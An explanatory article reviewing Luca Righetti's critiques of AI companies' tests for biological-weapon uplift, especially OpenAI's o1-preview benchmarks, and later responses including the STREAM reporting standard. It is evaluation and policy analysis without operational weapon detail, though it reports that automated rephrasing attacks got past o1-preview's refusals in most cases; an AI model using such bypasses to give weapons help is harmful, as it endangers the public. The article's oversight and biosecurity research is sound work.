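# Luca Righetti's critiques of AI companies' biological-risk evaluations

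## What does Righetti say is wrong with tests for dangerous biological capabilities?

Luca Righetti researches how artificial intelligence could affect national security, with a focus on biological weapons. In 2024, while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he published two essays on the tests that AI companies run to find out whether their models could help someone make such a weapon. He had previously worked at the UK government's Office for AI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he leads a team on national security risks from advanced AI, according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page. In his *Luca Righetti* profile for MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, he says he also collaborates with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and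 is a senior at the Forecasting Research Institute.

Both essays appeared in 2024 on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog that Ajeya Cotra created and edits. "Dangerous capability tests should be harder", published on 20 August, makes the general argument. "OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear", published on 21 November, applies it to OpenAI's o1-preview model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites with many readers in AI safety, also carried copies of the essays.

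### Why companies test, and what a failed test can show

The worry is that a model could give a novice (a person with little or no laboratory training) the kind of help that used to require an expert teacher. Leading AI companies have committed to testing for this regularly. The commitment comes from their own safety policies, their voluntary pledges to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for which Righetti is the corresponding author. Companies usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its safety tests.

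Companies have mostly used these tests to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Righetti calls this an inability argument, a term he takes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). First, a red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be unsafe, so the team designs proxy tests, which are easier tasks that stand in for the real ones. For example, to test whether a terrorist could get a weapon recipe from a chatbot, the team might ask the model questions about weapon development and treat a score of 50% or higher as dangerous.

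The red team needs a proxy that any model able to walk a novice through making a weapon could also pass. If a model fails such a proxy, it lacks the dangerous ability, but passing doesn't show whether it has the ability.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it through prompting, tools and extra training, a process researchers call elicitation. Clymer and colleagues also require that the model stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team be about as good as real attackers at finding routes to harm. Because testers will miss things, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, in which the model also fails easier versions of the task. They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong but weak in scalability, because sufficiently capable models will have some of the abilities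 in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise concludes that early safety cases will probably rest on inability, and that once models cross the capability thresholds, developers will instead have to argue that nobody can use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

### The ladder of tests

Righetti asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of an AI company who wants to know whether its newest model is dangerous. The executive could take costly precautions: keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under strict security, build much stronger refusals, or pause development until both are in place. The company runs a series of tests. Each test is harder than the last and gives a worrying result, and each time the executive must decide whether the result justifies these precautions.

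The first tests measure knowledge. Models already scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad participants, but sceptics could object that this only measured recall of things anyone can look up. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had therefore written a harder test. AISI (2024) put more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions to five models, which answered in free text. Human experts answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each one, and their scores formed the expert baseline for judging the models. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Some of the baseline came from very few people (two for each basic biology question, three for each chemistry question), and the institute itself wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

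Righetti thinks an executive could reasonably be unconcerned by this. Laboratory work follows protocols, step-by-step plans that people must adapt to their own equipment and conditions, and a new protocol often fails the first few times. He borrows the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis's comparison to baking meringues in someone else's kitchen. A model might know many obscure facts about viruses and still be no help when a protocol fails.

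The next test is troubleshooting. Experts give the model a protocol, describe what happened when someone tried it, and check whether the model finds the fault. FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, had run a test like this, and models scored well below PhD-level researchers. In the story, the executive releases the model. This is an inability argument in its simplest form, and it looks weaker in Righetti's footnotes than in his main text. He notes there that only the human researchers could use tools, and that a model with web search or extra training on similar questions might have done much better. Both omissions are gaps in elicitation, and an inability argument depends on elicitation. He also discloses that Open Philanthropy paid for the benchmark and that Cotra, his editor, investigated the grant.

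Even if next year's model passes, a novice may not know what to ask it, whereas an expert who hits a problem can describe it. The novice may also lack the tacit knowledge needed to act on a correct answer. This is practical knowledge that people seldom write down and mostly learn by doing or from colleagues. Someone who has never used a pipette, for example, will measure badly and contaminate samples however good the advice is. Righetti says such skills often take months to learn alongside experienced scientists.

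That calls for a test in which people handle materials by hand in a wet lab. One group uses the model, another uses only the internet, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. OpenAI had announced plans for what appeared to be such a study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. It reports a much larger trial that Righetti later helped lead.

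Even if a model clearly helped people in a wet-lab test, Righetti thinks sceptics could still raise credible objections. The participants may have learned to make something fairly harmless, when a truly dangerous virus takes more skill. They also had a professional laboratory, while most terrorists would be improvising in a garage with worse equipment and more unusual problems. And attackers would still have to get hold of materials and plan the attack, which could stop even people who had mastered the biology.

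### Why a pass settles so little

"All these tests have a weird one-directionality to them," Righetti writes in the August essay. A model that fails is probably safe, but nobody can yet tell whether one that passes is dangerous. A rule-out test is easier than the real threat, so a clear failure is reassuring. A rule-in test has to be hard and realistic enough that passing it shows the model has the dangerous ability. The tests that best support a claim of safety are therefore poorly suited to showing danger, because making a test easier strengthens the evidence from a failure and weakens the evidence from a pass.

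Clymer and colleagues write that developers can easily show that a model does have a dangerous capability by having it succeed at an array of proxy tasks. Righetti's ladder is a good reason to doubt this, because at every rung someone can accept the model's score on the proxy and still deny that it carries over to weapons.

If Righetti is read as saying that a pass provides no evidence, though, he overstates the asymmetry a little. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a later Forecasting Research Institute survey co-authored by Righetti, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points come to at least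 1,200 expected deaths a year. These are opinions, not measurements, but they come from the people a government would ask, and those people treat a pass as substantial evidence. Someone who starts out sceptical could still reasonably disagree.

Righetti wants tests to produce agreement. Each time models pass a test, companies write a harder one, which works as long as there is time for another round. He cited a set of 101 microbiology questions on which, by the UK institute's count, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If company executives were right about the pace of progress, he wrote, models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. Researchers use the term "saturation" for scores getting so high that a test no longer distinguishes between models.

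The forecast has held up well for the easier tests. In December 2025, AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were far beyond PhD-level experts on biology questions. Every frontier model it tested also beat experts at troubleshooting, the best by almost 90% in relative terms, against a human score of 44%. The first model to do so appeared in mid-2024, around the time Righetti was citing FutureHouse's more reassuring result. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 54%. AISI also says novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but it gives no success rates or comparison group, so readers can't work out how much the model helped. There is also still a gap between such measurements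 and an estimate of real-world risk, which Turner (2026) discusses in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

### The trial he would accept as evidence

Righetti would start by asking what test result would justify making companies bear very large costs. He cares about justification partly for political reasons, and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on a liberal state's duty to justify restrictions that people could otherwise reasonably reject.

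His "gold standard" is a large randomized controlled trial (RCT) in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half are randomly assigned AI mentors and the rest have only the internet, so that any difference in results comes from the mentors. Each participant gets $50,000 and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage, and must do everything alone, from finding a method and buying equipment to learning the manual skills. They have perhaps three months, with a large cash prize for success.

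Each feature corresponds to an objection a sceptic might raise to less demanding tests. The garage conditions address the complaint about professional laboratories, and the start-to-finish rule includes much of the work outside the biology. The harmless virus is the weak point, because someone who succeeds with it might still be unable to make a dangerous one, and no ethical trial can remove that doubt entirely. Righetti would weaken the design further for safety. Participants might work with a virus known to be defective, an expert could watch and intervene, and a trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most hazardous steps.

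He concedes that all this would cost far more than anything companies had announced, and that the exact trial might prove impractical or unethical. His more important proposal, in his view, doesn't depend on running that trial. He wants companies, experts and governments to agree in advance on some tests hard and realistic enough that a pass clearly calls for action. OpenAI's early work showed how hard this is. It had people complete written tasks and treated an expert's score of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but the researchers admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who judged the answers.

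Righetti has the same problem with his own trial. It isn't clear who counts as a non-expert, which virus they should attempt, or how many would have to succeed for the result to be alarming (5% or 50%). He also doesn't mention that a trial could easily be too small to detect a 5% success rate, which would frighten most governments if it held among people who want to make a weapon. If 5 of 100 people succeed with AI and none of 100 succeed without it, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just missing the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. Even a trial of that size would have cost $10 million in participants' budgets alone.

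Two years later, in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) was still calling for agreement on clear triggers for action before a crisis.

### What readers objected to

Some readers of the essay thought that instead of one decisive test, there should be several levels of test for several levels of danger. This seems right, and mostly compatible with what Righetti wants. His ladder already has levels, but it lacks a commitment for each one. For example, passing the troubleshooting test could trigger modest safeguards, and passing a wet-lab trial could trigger severe ones. Graded commitments would also fit the survey result better than a single threshold would, because a pass could justify some safeguards without justifying the most severe ones.

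Another reader disputed the idea that the need for hands-on skill protects anyone. This person had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, and pointed out that a great many people have spent a month in a laboratory, some of them with radical views. The meringue comparison is also less reassuring if many cooks can each make several attempts, even though any one of them may well fail the first time. One intern's experience is weak evidence of how long it takes to learn a whole procedure, and Righetti's estimate of months may still be right for a complete beginner. But the objection does weaken his case for testing novices. If plausible attackers include people with some training, a model that troubleshoots well is already a problem, and reassurance based on what beginners can't do doesn't apply to those attackers. A trial could settle some of this by recruiting people with a month or two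 of laboratory experience alongside the beginners.

The last objection to the gold standard is that both groups might succeed at a high rate. Righetti replied in the comments that this would be bad news. But he wrote that it would also mean AI is "not counterfactual", that is, people would have managed without it, so safeguards on models would probably do little to reduce the danger. His reply is sound for the task in the trial but doesn't extend to harder ones. If most people with an internet connection could make the harmless virus, the trial couldn't show what the model adds, and the model might still enable people to make a virus that few could make alone.

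## Did OpenAI's tests show that o1-preview could not help novices?

Three weeks after Righetti's August essay, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the system card of 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated the model's biological risk as "medium" and said that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. In his November essay for Planned Obsolescence, Righetti examines whether the test results support that claim.

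### What was at stake in the rating

The rating followed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, which had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. For CBRN threats, a model was rated medium if it gave existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat. It was rated high if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give people with only basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a threat.

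A high rating would have placed requirements on OpenAI that a medium rating did not. The company had committed not to deploy a model rated high until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI would also have had to strengthen its security against theft of the model.

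Refusals alone would have been a weak safeguard. OpenAI reports that when automated attacks rephrased requests o1-preview had refused, the model still refused only 44% of the time. Righetti adds that limits on access through OpenAI's own service would stop working if the model's weights leaked. The case for the model's safety therefore depended heavily on the claim that it could not help novices.

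OpenAI had reasonable evidence for rating o1-preview at least medium risk. Biology experts judged answers to long questions about biological threats, and for accuracy they preferred the model's answers to the best ones from human experts who had used the internet 72% of the time. Six other experts worked with the model for a week, and all found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered. Righetti doesn't dispute any of this, and he welcomes the move up from the "low" rating OpenAI gave its earlier model GPT-4o.

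Righetti questions why OpenAI stopped the rating at medium. OpenAI wrote that creating a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace," but it had no laboratory results to support this. It was developing wet-lab tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model without reporting any findings from them. Instead, it had three multiple-choice tests, which it listed under wet-lab skills and tacit knowledge.

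OpenAI's reason also has a problem that doesn't depend on what the tests found. The threshold for a high rating concerned meaningful help, and a model can help people with laboratory work without replacing their hands-on skills, as a teacher does. OpenAI's summary also doesn't address the other route to a high rating, in which a model helps an expert develop a new threat. Righetti doesn't discuss that route either.

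### Two questions for each test

The three tests can support OpenAI's claim only as rule-out tests, where failing the test shows that a model could not help a novice. Righetti therefore asks whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice and whether o1-preview clearly fails it. Both must be true. The test has to be easier because a model might fail a very hard test and still be a useful laboratory coach.

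ProtocolQA has questions about basic molecular biology protocols with errors deliberately added or details removed. Cloning Scenarios describes experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA, with questions about the outcome, such as the length of the resulting strand. Both belong to LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from FutureHouse. OpenAI made the remaining test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its questions cover tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the protocol.

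| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview's score | Comparison scores | Clear failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Plausibly | 74.5% without safety training; 73.1% near-final; 81% final | Experts with internet: about 79%. GPT-4o: 57.4% | No |
| Gryphon test (number of questions not given) | Hard to say, as no examples are public | 69.1% without safety training; 66.7% near-final; final not given | Experts: not given. GPT-4o: 66.7% | Unknown |
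| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | Doubtful | 39.4% without safety training; 36.4% near-final; final not given | Experts with DNA software: 60%. Guessing: 20%. GPT-4o: 39.4% | Below experts, but without their tools |

The scores that Righetti quotes match the system card, but he misattributes 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% to a near-final version of o1-preview. In OpenAI's charts, those scores belong to a research version without the launch model's additional safety training, and the near-final version scored slightly lower on all three tests. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the research version is the better guide to what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, and the final model scored higher than both earlier versions on ProtocolQA.

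The clearest case is ProtocolQA, where Righetti thinks a failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's claim. But the final o1-preview model scored about as well as experts who could search the internet. OpenAI didn't mention the experts' score, which FutureHouse had published. The test had 108 questions, so the margin of error is seven or eight percentage points either way. That is too wide to show that o1-preview beat the experts, but matching them is enough to rule out a clear failure. In August, Righetti had cited FutureHouse's troubleshooting results as an example of models still failing a test.

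The Gryphon result is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but the research version scored 2.4 points higher and the near-final launch model only tied. Without an expert baseline, 69% could be a poor score or an excellent one. Righetti points out that many multiple-choice tests contain faulty questions. Experts agreed that the answers were correct for only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a popular graduate-level science test. If the Gryphon test had similar faults, 69% might be close to the best possible score. An average could also hide much better performance on some pathogens than on others.

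The faulty-question theory is speculative, but the pattern of scores gives it a little support. All five model versions in OpenAI's chart scored between 66.7% and 70%, while the same models' scores on ProtocolQA differed by as much as 17 points. The scores may have hit a ceiling, or better reasoning may not help with facts that a model has never seen, in which case the scores reflect a real gap in knowledge. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by giving the test to a few experts.

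### The repeated 39.4%

Cloning Scenarios is the only test on which o1-preview was measurably behind experts. The model scored 39.4%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. That puts it just under halfway from chance to expert performance ((39.4 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.485).

But the model's score of 39.4% is only 13 correct answers out of 33. If the questions are a random sample of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 56%, which is 12% to 91% of the way from chance to the experts' score. The interval excludes the experts' 60%, so the gap is probably real, though the experts' score has its own error. Righetti notes that the gap could also be larger, because FutureHouse thought its experts would have done better if they had tried harder.

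Righetti found it suspicious that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4%, and wondered in a footnote whether something was wrong with the measurement. He thought the dataset had 41 questions. OpenAI used 33, the same number that US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, found in the public version of LAB-Bench. The larger number probably includes questions that FutureHouse keeps private. Thirteen correct answers out of 33 is 39.4%, and twelve is 36.4%, the remaining model's score. No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%.

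This explains the figure itself but only part of the coincidence. Scores on 33 questions move in steps of three points, which makes ties common. Even so, if five models each had an independent 39% chance of getting any question right, four or more of them would tie less than 1% of the time. But OpenAI's models weren't independent. They were closely related and answered the same questions, and OpenAI scored each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts, which removes much of the luck. Models that tend to get the same questions right would tie more often. A list of which questions each model got right would settle the matter, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

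No whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives the 74.5% score on ProtocolQA. A total of 80.5 would, so OpenAI may have given half credit when two answers tied.

Even a clear failure on Cloning Scenarios would be weak evidence that o1-preview could not help novices. FutureHouse built the test to see whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. Some viruses may need simpler cloning than the questions describe, and some CBRN threats need no cloning at all. Keeping track of DNA fragments on paper is also very different from working at a bench. The test therefore does badly on Righetti's first question.

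### Could o1-preview have scored higher?

The experts who scored 60% had specialised DNA software and typically took between ten minutes and an hour over each question. OpenAI's models had no such software and had to solve each problem in one go, whereas a person would break it into steps. Taking the most common of 32 answers was more generous than accepting a single attempt, but it still didn't let the models use the software or work in steps.

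The US government's AISI ran a test that partly addressed this. It gave o1-preview and other models a programming environment with software for analysing DNA and simulating cloning, according to its joint report with UK AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools significantly improved o1-preview's score on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but had "no clear effect" on cloning. Righetti reports the cloning result even though it counts against his own suggestion, and adds that some models did slightly worse with the tools.

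The pilot is weak evidence that tools can't help. A true improvement of ten points would show up as about three more correct answers, which is well within the noise. The institutes had also tuned their set-up for Claude. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of the full o1 model that December, it had trouble calling tools, and they warned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of their tests. The pilot does show that giving a model the software isn't enough by itself.

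Righetti also suggests that a novice working with o1-preview might have scored above 60%. He cites OpenAI's earlier results on long biology questions, where novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, even though OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored around zero. He had to combine these numbers from several documents, and he acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between.

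Later evidence goes against this suggestion but supports the worry behind it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to several 2025 models with novices who had only the internet. On a mixture of LAB-Bench questions, novices with models scored 42%, while a model working alone scored 60.5%, apparently because the novices didn't know how to use the models well. The sample was small, with ten participants sharing the multiple-choice work. But across all the tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate how well a novice would do with it, but the novice may still gain a great deal.

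A model's scores can also rise after its release as people get better at using it. Righetti cites a Google team that connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised debugging tools several months after its release and raised its cybersecurity scores from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. OpenAI's own system card contains a similar warning from METR, which tested o1-preview on tasks requiring it to act independently. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities and thought that few of the failures it saw reflected fundamental limits. None of METR's tasks were about biology, but they involved the same model in the same few weeks.

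One way to allow for this is to forecast the improvement. Righetti contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which found that its Claude 3 model didn't reach its CBRN warning thresholds but put a 30% chance on the model doing so within three months. He originally described this as a forecast about ASL-3, Anthropic's level for models that need much stronger safeguards. He corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that the forecast was about the "Yellow Line", a lower threshold at which Anthropic only commits to building harder tests. The corrected example is less dramatic, but Anthropic still published an estimate of what its tests might have missed. OpenAI had promised in its framework to forecast risks and to test versions of its models adapted for misuse. The o1-preview card has no such forecast for biology, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it adapted the model for any of these three tests.

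### Whether similar tests agree

Righetti also wanted OpenAI to try other troubleshooting tests. One was BioLP-bench, on which o1-preview scored 36%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o and an estimated 38% for experts. o1-preview was also roughly level with experts on ProtocolQA.

In a comment on the essay, BioLP-bench's author called the results of supposedly similar tests "highly inconsistent" and said that nobody knew why. Righetti replied that BioLP-bench might simply be about twice as hard as ProtocolQA, since experts and o1-preview both scored about half as much on it. He said he would be more worried if a model matched experts on one test and not the other. The author answered that the experts might not be comparable, because he had used graduate students and FutureHouse had used PhD-level scientists. He added that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA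 but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench.

Righetti's explanation works for o1-preview but not for Claude or GPT-4o. Claude reached about 60% of the experts' score on ProtocolQA and under 20% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o reached about two thirds and under half. Guessing explains some of the gap between the tests, since ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, but a difference in difficulty alone wouldn't put Claude so close to GPT-4o on ProtocolQA and so far behind it on BioLP-bench. So the tests probably measure somewhat different skills, and it isn't known which of them a novice in a laboratory needs most. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considers a later virology troubleshooting test much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench, partly because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making pathogens.

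### How far the critique goes

Righetti concludes that he can't tell from these tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and adds, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." He also says that he could do this analysis only because OpenAI published so much, and that other companies gave far less detail. He questions whether Cloning Scenarios is relevant to CBRN risk at all, although Open Philanthropy's funding of both LAB-Bench tests, which he discloses again here, could have given him a reason to overstate their importance.

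Righetti doesn't discuss some evidence in the system card that favors OpenAI. Outside scientists who tried the model on scientific tasks found that it left out safety warnings and suggested unsuitable ways to contain chemicals. They didn't think people could rely on it where physical safety was at stake. These flaws are evidence that it would guide laboratory work poorly, although they may matter less to someone willing to take risks.

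Other evidence in the same card doesn't fit easily with a claim that o1-preview couldn't help novices. When OpenAI's expert judges compared written answers, they also considered which procedure would be easier to carry out successfully in a wet lab, and they chose o1-preview's over the human expert's 74% of the time. Nobody tried the procedures, but these judgements are more relevant to whether a novice could follow the model's instructions than a question about the length of a DNA strand is.

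Righetti is right that the three tests did not establish OpenAI's conclusion, though it may still have been correct. In one test, the model performed about as well as experts. Another had no baseline, and the last was too small and too far from laboratory work to support the conclusion. According to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), by July 2025 the company was treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability, but that doesn't show what o1-preview could do ten months earlier.

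OpenAI could reply that its framework never required it to prove that a model was unable to help novices. It had committed to hold back a model if it found, or forecast, that the model had reached high risk, so unclear evidence allowed a release. Righetti's check instead requires a company to show that a model clearly fails before saying that it is unable to help. His standard is the right one here because OpenAI stated as fact that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats. The three results would have supported a weaker statement, that OpenAI had found no proof of high risk and was still running the tests that might provide it.

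## How did AI companies and other evaluators respond?

On 5 December 2024, two weeks after Righetti's second essay, OpenAI published a system card for the full version of o1 that filled several of the gaps he had found. OpenAI reported expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test it had written with Gryphon Scientific. It rewrote ProtocolQA's 108 multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and had 19 PhD scientists answer them too. It added BioLP-bench, one of the tests Righetti had asked for, and dropped Cloning Scenarios. But OpenAI reached the same conclusion about novices, for the same reason, and again rated the model medium.

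The timing doesn't show that the essay caused any of this. OpenAI doesn't mention the essay in the card's biology section. It had probably started the work before the essay appeared, because two weeks is very little time to recruit 19 scientists, test them and mark their answers.

### What the expert scores showed

The tacit-knowledge results supported Righetti's critique. He had complained that nobody could tell whether o1-preview's score of about 69% was good or bad. The median expert scored 57%, and every model OpenAI tested did better. OpenAI also reported that no model beat the "consensus" score of 80%, which is what a panel would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question. A novice would probably not have even one expert to ask, so the median is the better comparison for OpenAI's claim. In a later system card, OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert at 63%. Unless the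 questions had changed, o1-preview had done better than about four in five experts.

These scores are also evidence against Righetti's guess that faulty questions might make 69% close to the best possible score, because a panel of experts can reach 80%.

The open-ended ProtocolQA results favoured OpenAI. On the multiple-choice version, o1-preview had roughly matched experts, but when models had to write their own answers, all of them scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI calls the open-ended version "harder and more realistic". Its realism makes the result more relevant to what a novice needs, but because the test is harder, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. On BioLP-bench, o1 scored 33–34%, slightly below the experts' average.

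OpenAI also used 350 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The questions were an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which virologists describe a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong. o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o. The card has no human score for this test, but OpenAI later gave the human average as 40%, which would put even GPT-4o slightly above the average human.

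The new card also covered whether o1 could help experts develop new threats. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that had no safety training. They rated 22 of them medium risk, 12 low and none high.

Open-ended ProtocolQA was the only test that came close to the clear failure Righetti's method requires. OpenAI still had no laboratory results to support its claim about hands-on skills. Biology experts who compared written procedures judged o1's easier to carry out than a human expert's 80% of the time.

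### From inability to precaution

In its 16 April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI dropped the claim about non-experts from its biology summary. It wrote instead that several tests put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats. It expected models to cross the high-risk threshold soon, but judged that o3 had not.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise, or what result would change its mind. He wrote that o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of the four biology tests. This slightly overstates o3's performance, because on open-ended ProtocolQA only a version with web browsing and no trained refusals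 reached the expert median. The criticism still holds, since OpenAI never said which score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

Stein-Perlman found the same problem at other companies. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores, and Anthropic didn't explain how it knew that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the danger threshold. He also thought companies often failed to draw out their models' full abilities. He cited an example from outside biology, a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which the model's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 once the company counted several attempts instead of one.

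Anthropic released the larger Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. The safeguards include automated filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it called the step precautionary and provisional, and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Treating unclear evidence as a reason to add safeguards is much closer to what Righetti had asked for than OpenAI's decision to release o1-preview without them when its evidence was unclear.

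Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined whether tests like these could support such a decision. They looked at eight AI companies and found nothing published about biological-risk tests by four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Even Anthropic, the most thorough, left out basic facts. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon with or without the model's help. The group without it scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant added risk at five times that score. Taken literally, the threshold would be 125%, but Anthropic didn't say whether scores could go above 100%.

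Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Righetti gave feedback on their article, so their agreement with him isn't entirely independent.

OpenAI took a similar step that July. In its *ChatGPT agent* card, the company treated the product as High capability in biology while saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help novices. Google DeepMind and xAI also said in 2025 that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now had to argue that their safeguards would stop people from misusing these models.

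In a comment under his own post, Stein-Perlman said he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions in practice. Anthropic's decision in May and OpenAI's in July are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because both companies linked extra safeguards to what their models could do in biology. But neither company had published a rule saying which combination of scores would require those safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed to the decisions.

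### A standard for reporting tests

In August 2025, McCaslin, Righetti and six co-authors proposed STREAM, a checklist of what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks, to address the missing information. They drew heavily on a checklist that Righetti had developed in 2024 for analysing CBRN test reports, and revised STREAM with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

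STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover how a test is relevant to a specific threat, how it was built and graded, how the model's capabilities were elicited, how the model scored, what human or other baseline was used, and how the company interpreted the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies.

One criterion, taken directly from Righetti's first essay, is that a company must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. For full credit, the company must give the score ranges and say whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A lower score from a model is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only minor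 evidence of danger and calls for more testing. Another criterion requires a company to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

All the information must appear in the model's own report. The o1-preview card would have broken this rule because it did not include an expert score for ProtocolQA.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help an attacker. A company can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. Companies can also black out parts of an example question. They therefore have little excuse for omitting harmless facts, such as the number of questions or the range of possible scores.

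STREAM grades only the reporting, and it warns against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a terrible test, though outsiders could then see that the test was terrible. The first version doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of human uplift, which may provide better evidence than benchmarks.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all written before it existed. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most. OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Seven of the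 criteria were not met, even partially, by any report. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

These grades involve judgement, and the people awarding them had also helped write the standard. Two of the three authors graded most of the tests separately, then all three settled disagreements. Only one did the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent each company's safety team a draft of its grades and considered any objections before finalising the grades. A spreadsheet published with the paper gives the details.

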